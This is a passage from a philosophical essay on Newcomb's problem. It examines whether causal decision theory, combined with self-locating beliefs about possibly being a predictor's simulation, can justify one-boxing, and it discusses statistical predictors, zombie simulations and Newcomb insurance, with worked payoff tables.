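If the prediction changes abruptly with your probability of one-boxing, there may be no self-locating beliefs that let CDT approve the best policy. Suppose the predictor can tell how likely you are to one-box and fills the opaque box only if that probability is at least 0.9. Your best policy is to one-box with a probability of exactly 0.9, which is worth $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,000,100. CDT can approve of mixing two acts only if they look equally good. The original always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so your credence in being the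 prediction would have to balance that $1,000 exactly. If the opaque prize were $2,000,000, the best policy and the predictor's rule would be the same, but that credence would no longer make the two acts look equally good. Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on how much the outcomes are worth, so no single set of beliefs can work for both games.

They prove that for at least one problem with a jump in it, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions makes CDT approve the best policy. The first condition is that you give some credence to being any exact copy of you that may exist, and regard your act as making the copy's act more likely. The second is that you give no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

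The method also requires everyone who randomises to do so independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with a game in which you can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or decline. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If you and the simulation each toss your own coin to choose a box, you win half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. If your coins always match, you always pay for an empty box, so you should decline. But CDT rules out declining, because whatever you believe about the simulation, the box it is less likely to take has at least an even chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for that box looks better than declining.

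This assumption fits badly with an exact simulation. If you "toss a coin" in your head, a simulation that reproduces your thinking step by step also reproduces the toss, so the two results match. For the results to differ, you need a source of randomness that the simulation doesn't share. The difficulty doesn't arise in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the best policy involves no randomising, but it shows that this approach treats you and the simulation as separate choosers. Someone who chooses one output for both herself and the simulation has no trouble declining the boxes, because she considers only what happens when both do the same.

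### What the credence is about

When the predictor tosses her coin and simulates you after tails, a credence of 1/3 that you are the simulation concerns a matter of fact. A simulation is either running or not, and if it is, you are either the simulated person or the one in the room. Someone who could see the whole set-up could tell you if you were wrong. When she consults a table of statistics instead, there is no simulated person you could be, so it is hard to say what you would be 1/3 confident of.

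A belief about who you are should respond to evidence about who you are, but Cooper and colleagues deliberately design their framework so that it need not. This counts against the reply that you really might be the prediction. They explain their choice with twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. A twin who can see that her shoes are red knows which of the two she is, so CDT tells her to defect, even though the other twin will choose as she does. For CDT to tell her to cooperate, she must keep some credence in being the twin with blue shoes. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. With those payoffs and a credence of 1/2 in being each twin, cooperating is better for her by 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

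She keeps the credence only because the other twin's choice depends on hers, not because she has forgotten what colour her shoes are or suspects that her eyes deceive her. The framework would treat experience the same way as shoe colour, which lets you keep a credence of 1/2 that you are the prediction even if you know that you are conscious and the prediction is not.

The freedom to choose weights is another problem. When Cooper and colleagues model the medicated Dorothea with one simulation for each decision, her credence in being herself is 1/3. When they use GGT, it is 1/6. (They reach 1/6 by the same shortcut that gives the 75% predictor a weight of 1/2. A weight their definition does allow would make it 1/5.) She has the same evidence in both models and should cooperate in both. If these credences were opinions about who she is, at most one could be right. The table for the 75% predictor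 has the same problem, since nothing about you or the predictor makes 2/5 more accurate than 10/11.

The credences read more naturally as a device for making CDT agree with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues come close to saying this when they remark that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. You set the credences by asking how the world depends on your policy, and the same credences then work for any prizes. This rules out the crudest kind of rigging and makes the result mathematically substantial, but it doesn't make the credences actual beliefs.

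*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post from February 2024 that defends a different combination of views, objects to choosing beliefs in this way. It responds to people who reject thirding because it leads evidential decision theorists to accept bets that lose money for certain. The post calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust how you think the world is to suit your view of how you ought to act. For example, you may be unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct, but that would be an odd reason to be unsure how likely it is that a coin landed heads. Under the thresholds in the table above, two people with the same evidence about the 75% predictor would need different credences in tails, 2/3 for the causal decision theorist and 1/2 for the evidential one.

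Conitzer had urged similar caution in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, before he worked on GGT. He showed that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her ex ante payoff in games where the winnings from each waking add up. But he warned that people can act strangely in such games for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, and he didn't think the result necessarily settled which beliefs were correct.

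If the credences are only a device, they can't give a causal decision theorist the causal reason to one-box that Aaronson and Neal offered. If she is certain that she is the original and merely assigns a weight to the prediction, she doesn't think her act might fill the box. She one-boxes because it is the best policy, and the weights are a way of putting that reason in CDT's terms. A two-boxer can accept every theorem and still take both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

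The functional standard does better than the behavioural one here. If your evidence includes only what you share with your functional duplicates, you can't rule out being an exact zombie simulation, and your credence that you are one is about an actual machine. A causal decision theorist who accepts this contested view of evidence has a reason to one-box against a predictor who runs such a simulation. She has no such reason if the predictor instead proves what she will do or relies on statistics, because neither method creates a duplicate of her.

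### Halfers, planners and two-boxers since 2024

Later writers on forgetful decision-makers disagree about which of these ideas to keep. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) criticises the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He considers a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, and shows that her best bet is the same whether she judges it beforehand or on waking. With this strategy, no series of bets is certain to take a thirder's money, though a halfer can still face such a series.

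*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and blames CDT for the halfer's losses. It concedes that a halfer who follows CDT will accept a bet that leads to a certain loss, but says that one who follows EDT can refuse it. It argues that CDT normally applies when the other relevant factors are already in the past. On Tuesday, Beauty's Monday decision is in the past, but on Monday she hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. In Newcomb's problem, a simulation likewise chooses before the original does, but this makes no difference because a simulation that one-boxes gets the original an extra $1,000,000 whatever the original then chooses.

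Other researchers dispense with self-locating beliefs altogether. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends judging each possible change of strategy by its effect on the payoff expected at the outset, at least when the player is a team or an AI system. This is partly because a player who reasons from where she is needs beliefs about being at decision points that her own strategy never reaches, and it is unclear what those beliefs should be. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) keeps the CDT test as a tool for computation, which doesn't require anyone to believe that they might be someone else. Finding the best strategy can be extremely hard, but an algorithm can more easily look for one that no change at a single decision point would improve.

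Neal takes the opposite view from Cooper and colleagues about the 75% predictor, though his 2026 paper doesn't cite theirs. He argues that someone could build a moderately accurate predictor today by using statistical patterns in how different kinds of people choose. Such a predictor creates no second conscious being, so you know that you are the original, and Neal concludes that CDT is right to recommend taking both boxes. Under GGT, you should one-box if your choice is evidence of what the predictor predicted, because all that matters is how your expectations about the predictor vary with your policy, not why they vary.

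The definition of a dependent process is broad enough to include a gene, because your policy can also give you evidence about your genes. Suppose you think that the more inclined you are to chew gum, the more likely you are to carry Yudkowsky's gene for throat abscesses. You could then give the gene a weight and count it among the things you might be, and CDT would advise you to give up gum in order to cause yourself not to have the gene. You can avoid this result by denying, as some evidential decision theorists do, that your choice is evidence about the gene once you have taken account of your own inclinations. But EDT needs the same defence, so identifying with whatever behaves as you do hasn't helped you to distinguish a predictor from a gene.

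## Whether accurate prediction requires a conscious simulation

Neal thinks that whether a predictor resembles a gene depends on how she makes her predictions. In his 2026 paper, he argues that a predictor who relies on statistics is like the gene, so you should take both boxes. But he thinks a predictor who is almost never wrong must be simulating your thoughts. In that case, if functionalism is true, CDT recommends one-boxing for the reason he gave in 2006. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer either way. But he says very little about a predictor who is almost never wrong and whose simulation has no experience.

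### A predictor built from statistics

Neal argues that somebody with enough money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today, although philosophers have often dismissed it as science fiction. According to Neal, EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor does slightly better than chance. The predictor could achieve this by sorting people into groups using facts such as birthplace, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy, then finding out how many people in each group one-box and basing predictions on that.

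She has to convince a sample of people that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy and watch what they choose, because people who are only asked what they would do may act differently when the money is real. If their choices would let her predict with that accuracy, she can start playing honestly. If not, she tries again with new people and a lower accuracy.

Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of his invented examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If she predicted the more common choice in each group, she would correctly predict 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To even this out, she predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger group. She then correctly predicts 77% of each type.

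We can use his figures to work out the average winnings, to the nearest $1,000:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers win far more on average, but only because most of them are in the smaller group, where every opaque box is full. Within each group, two-boxers win $1,000 more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

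The predictor can be right much more than 77% of the time without simulating anyone. In another example, nine-tenths of people belong to a group that never one-boxes, and 40% of the remaining tenth one-box. If she predicts two-boxing for everyone in the large group and one-boxing for 94% of the small one, she will be right about 94% of the time, even though most of the small group two-box. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that she is simulating anyone.

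These figures are invented, but Neal also discusses a real experiment from 1992. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, and the prizes were worth only about a dollar. Afterwards, the researchers found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

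This is a proper Newcomb problem only if you believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to you whichever choice you make. If you knew how Cassandra treated your group, as her philosophy student does, your choice would give you no further evidence about what is in the box. She can avoid this by using facts you don't know about yourself, such as your gene variants, or by keeping the groups secret.

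Your private thoughts are harder for the predictor to deal with. If you think of an argument for two-boxing that seems unusually clever, you may doubt that her statistics account for it. Neal proves that private knowledge makes no difference if you have no reason to think the groups you belong to differ from the others. He can't guarantee that real people would be in this position, but his argument only requires a case we can imagine without fantastic technology.

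### One prediction for everybody

Neal argues for two-boxing when the predictor is statistical, starting from simpler cases. In the first, which resembles Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theorists can agree that you should smoke if you enjoy it, because you can already infer from your desire to smoke that you probably have the lesion.

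He then changes the case to block this reply. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows all the facts, but the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that recommends smoking. Because your desires give you no advance evidence about whether you have the lesion, EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but he thinks you should still smoke.

His next case is the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction about everybody. She has found out what proportion of a population would one-box. If it is more than half, she fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise she fills nobody's. Suppose you know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, find these equally likely at first, and think of yourself as typical. If you one-box, the probability that most people one-box is

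(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

According to EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000.

One-boxers can't defend their choice by pointing to their winnings here, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because they all treat their own choice as evidence of what most people do. Neal compares this to voting in a large election, where your decision to vote may be a sign that people like you will turn out but doesn't cause them to.

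He then returns to the usual problem, with a separate prediction for each person. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading, and a predictor who might use church records, library loans or bowling scores. You could never trace all the links between your choice and her prediction. He argues that if you did trace them, you would take both boxes whatever you found, so you should take both without tracing them.

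The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this step in a passage that Neal quotes. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only until you know the links, so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with one-boxing before you know them and two-boxing afterwards. The average winnings above show that people can end up richer without having chosen better, but they don't refute Ahmed, because you don't know which group you are in.

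Functional decision theory probably recommends two-boxing here too, as it does in MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English. Neal agrees with MacAskill that this weakens the case for the theory. It could recommend one-boxing if you imagined your decision function giving a different answer in everyone the predictor had studied, but Neal finds this extravagant.

### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

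Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor right 9,999 times in 10,000. Sorting people into finer groups helps up to a point. But if the predictor uses details as fine as the strengths of the connections between your brain cells, nobody she has studied will be similar enough to you for their choice to help predict yours. She would have to understand how brains work and use the details to follow your thoughts. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory, and even a few such people matter at this level of accuracy. If one person in 5,000 chose as unpredictably as a coin toss, she would be wrong once in 10,000 times even if she was always right about everyone else.

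This claim about human beings could be false. Mathematics doesn't limit how accurately the predictor can predict from groups. If one measurable trait settled how nearly everyone chose, she would only have to measure it. The claim is more plausible for people who are still wavering than for people who made up their minds years ago. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares describes a limited predictor called Omicron, who can foresee that you will one-box but not what you would draw. If such a predictor is possible, near-perfect accuracy about this one choice doesn't require simulating all your thoughts.

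Neal accepts that a detailed simulation of you could be conscious without predicting your choice very well. According to quantum physics, nobody can copy the exact state of your brain without disturbing it. Neal thinks a predictor could probably, in principle, measure enough to create a conscious being very like you, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently.

A computer program would be easy to copy exactly, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how humans should choose. He also says it is unclear whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings would contain two conscious beings or one.

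A conscious simulation may also break the rules of the problem. Neal requires you to know how the game works, including that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If you might be the simulation, you don't know this, because she may be waiting for your answer before she fills the real boxes. Neal accepts that this isn't a Newcomb problem on a strict reading, but he thinks that on that reading no Newcomb problem can have a near-perfect predictor. If we still count it as a Newcomb problem, CDT favours one-boxing by the usual $499,500. EDT favours it by nearly $999,000 because, as Neal explains, it also counts what the other version of you will probably do, and each version contributes $499,500.

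He concludes that the near-perfect predictor, who makes one-boxing most appealing, gives us no reason to prefer EDT to CDT. But this conclusion relies on the simulation being conscious. If you are certain the simulation has no experience, you know the predictor has already filled the boxes. You then face a near-perfect predictor in a Newcomb problem that meets even the strict conditions, and EDT and CDT disagree again.

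### Several unreliable simulations

Neal works out his majority-vote case for three simulations. The original and each simulation randomise separately, one-boxing with probability p. At least two of the simulations will one-box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The original's expected winnings are

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

If everyone is certain to one-box, the original's expected payoff is $1,000,000. The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when the probability of one-boxing, p, is about 0.999833, which means two-boxing roughly once in 6,000 games. The extra eight cents comes from the rare games in which the original takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

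CDT leads to the same value of p. You have a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. You have a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and then your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two acts are equally good when

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000

which is true when p is 0.999833. If you considered a slightly higher p, two-boxing would look better, and if you considered a slightly lower one, one-boxing would, so you would return to the same value.

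Neal thinks this refutes the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must always choose alike. If your results always matched, you would gain nothing by randomising. But it doesn't refute the view that you settle a shared output, because that output can be a probability, with separate random events determining what each of you does. Someone who chose one value of p for all four would also choose 0.999833. If the simulations were zombies, she would still choose that value, but a causal decision theorist who was certain of being the original would take both boxes every time.

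### Betting on the predictor

Ahmed devised a variant called Newcomb insurance, partly to answer the charge that one-boxers could always have done better by taking both boxes. The opaque box holds either $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. If you bet that she was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. Betting that she was right is therefore better if her accuracy is above 75%.

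| Your plan | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If you compare complete plans, you should never bet that the predictor was right. Whatever she predicted, two-boxing and betting that she was wrong pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting that she was right. One-boxing and betting that she was wrong also always pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting that she was right. But once you have chosen your boxes, under CDT you should bet that an 80% accurate predictor was right. A causal decision theorist therefore ends up with a plan that was certain to pay less than another available plan. Two-boxers make the same criticism of one-boxers, so Ahmed argues that it can't be a reason to prefer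 CDT.

Neal replies that a statistical predictor couldn't run this game. A causal decision theorist choosing between the two plans that bet against the predictor can't settle on either. If she leans towards two-boxing, she expects that the predictor foresaw this, so two-boxing will probably lose her $25 and one-boxing would bring her $75. If she then leans towards one-boxing, she expects that the predictor foresaw that too, so two-boxing will probably bring her $175.

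He imagines a participant pressing a button that switches her provisional choice back and forth until a timer runs out at a moment she can't foresee. Her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed the button, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner. Statistics can't capture this, so even a predictor with only 80% accuracy would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. The argument works only if many participants would deliberate this way. He answers that we can't leave them out, because the game is supposed to test the theory they follow.

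The indecision goes away if the simulation is conscious, because the agent then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and she expects the other one to choose as she does. Of the four plans, only one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right still looks best after she has chosen it. This plan earns about $125, and EDT recommends it too.

### An accurate simulation without experience

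Neal considers only in a footnote the possibility that functionalism is false. If it is, a detailed simulation of thought might be impossible, which would leave only statistical methods, or it might be possible but produce a zombie. In the zombie case he would take both boxes, as he would against a predictor who used statistics.

CDT gives the same advice in both cases if you are certain that you are the original, but the support he found for that advice doesn't carry over as easily to exact simulation. Against the statistical predictor, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same group. If the predictor runs an exact zombie of each contestant, every contestant is in effect a group of one, and the opaque box is full exactly when the contestant one-boxes. A two-boxer can still insist that she would have got nothing by one-boxing, but she can't cite any two-boxer who won more than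 the one-boxers.

The connection between your choice and the prediction also differs. Growing up in the same town may have influenced both you and the people the predictor studied, but if you think of a new argument today, their choices don't change. An exact zombie would have thought of the same argument. Neal could answer that his second lesion also works by changing how people reason. But the lesion gives you cancer whether your reasoning leads you to smoke or abstain, whereas the zombie's answer depends on where the reasoning leads.

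The two cases differ more sharply in Newcomb insurance. Neal defends CDT by arguing that a statistical predictor can't run the game and that a conscious simulation makes it harmless. An exact zombie simulation could run it, because it would press its simulated button at the same moments as the original pressed the real one. A causal decision theorist who knew that she was the original would face the same problem again, and Ahmed's objection would apply to her. Neal does doubt that any simulation could keep up with such unstable deliberation, since the smallest inaccuracy might grow until it changed the result, but this doubt applies to conscious simulations too.

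At the end of the paper, he calls functional decision theory superfluous when an accurate simulation is conscious, because CDT then recommends one-boxing anyway. He admits it is hard to say whether a simulation could be too accurate to count as statistics and yet not accurate enough to be conscious. Anyone who rejects functionalism can offer the exact zombie as an example, but a functionalist would have to look among less exact simulations.

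### Making the simulation coarser

An argument from online discussions of Newcomb's problem starts with an exact simulation of you. Whatever makes no difference to how many boxes you take is gradually removed, until what remains is plainly not a person. The predictor is still as accurate as before, so the case for one-boxing seems just as strong. If you should still one-box, your reason can't be that you might be the simulation.

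The table shows what happens to two of the reasons for one-boxing as the predictor uses less and less:

| What the predictor uses | Could you be it, if functionalism is true? | Does your reasoning settle its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact simulation of you and the room | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without details you would never notice | Yes | Yes |
| Your thoughts about the boxes and little else | Doubtful | Yes |
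| Only your comparison of the two options | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the comparison decides your choice |
| A proof of what you will choose | No | Yes |
| A statistic about people like you | No | No |

If you are a functionalist, the idea that you might be the simulation first becomes doubtful when the predictor leaves out things you can notice. For example, you can feel your chair and wonder what to have for lunch. A model of your thoughts about the boxes needs neither experience, so if you have them, it seems that you aren't the model. If noticing the chair led you to take both boxes, the predictor would have to include it. But if you notice the chair and still one-box, the predictor can leave it out, and your reason for one-boxing must be something other than the possibility that you are the simulation.

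What you notice is an imperfect test, though, because a sketchy scene can seem complete in a dream, and a coarse simulation might be just as convinced that it was in a fully furnished room. As the model loses detail, a functionalist should probably become gradually less confident that she could be the model. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing until her credence falls to 1/1001, so she might keep one-boxing long after the idea seemed far-fetched. She would stop much sooner if the prizes were closer in size, although the money doesn't affect whether the model is conscious.

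Neal also mentions a conscious simulation so inaccurate that it notices inconsistencies in its surroundings. It can work out that it is the simulation, so it should one-box, while the original notices nothing wrong and should take both boxes. The predictor would then be wrong about everyone who reasoned this way. An inaccurate conscious simulation can therefore predict such people only if it can't detect its inaccuracies.

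A model that only compares the two options, like Omicron's, doesn't represent a room or have thoughts about who or what it is, so few functionalists would think they could be that model. Even with models this simple or simpler, the view that you determine an output you share with the model still gives you a reason to one-box, as long as the predictor's answer depends on how you reason. EDT can recommend one-boxing even against a predictor who uses statistics.

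Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue would not accept even the first row, though she could still take seriously the idea that she was Lewis's flesh-and-blood replica.

The argument from coarser simulations refutes the view that you should one-box against every accurate predictor because you might be her simulation. Neal doesn't hold this view, since he would take both boxes if the predictor's model were too coarse to be conscious. But if Omicron can predict settled one-boxers and two-boxers almost perfectly without a conscious simulation, Neal can't say that near-perfect prediction always requires one. He would have to advise Omicron's contestants to take both boxes, and nearly everyone who followed his advice would leave with $1,000.
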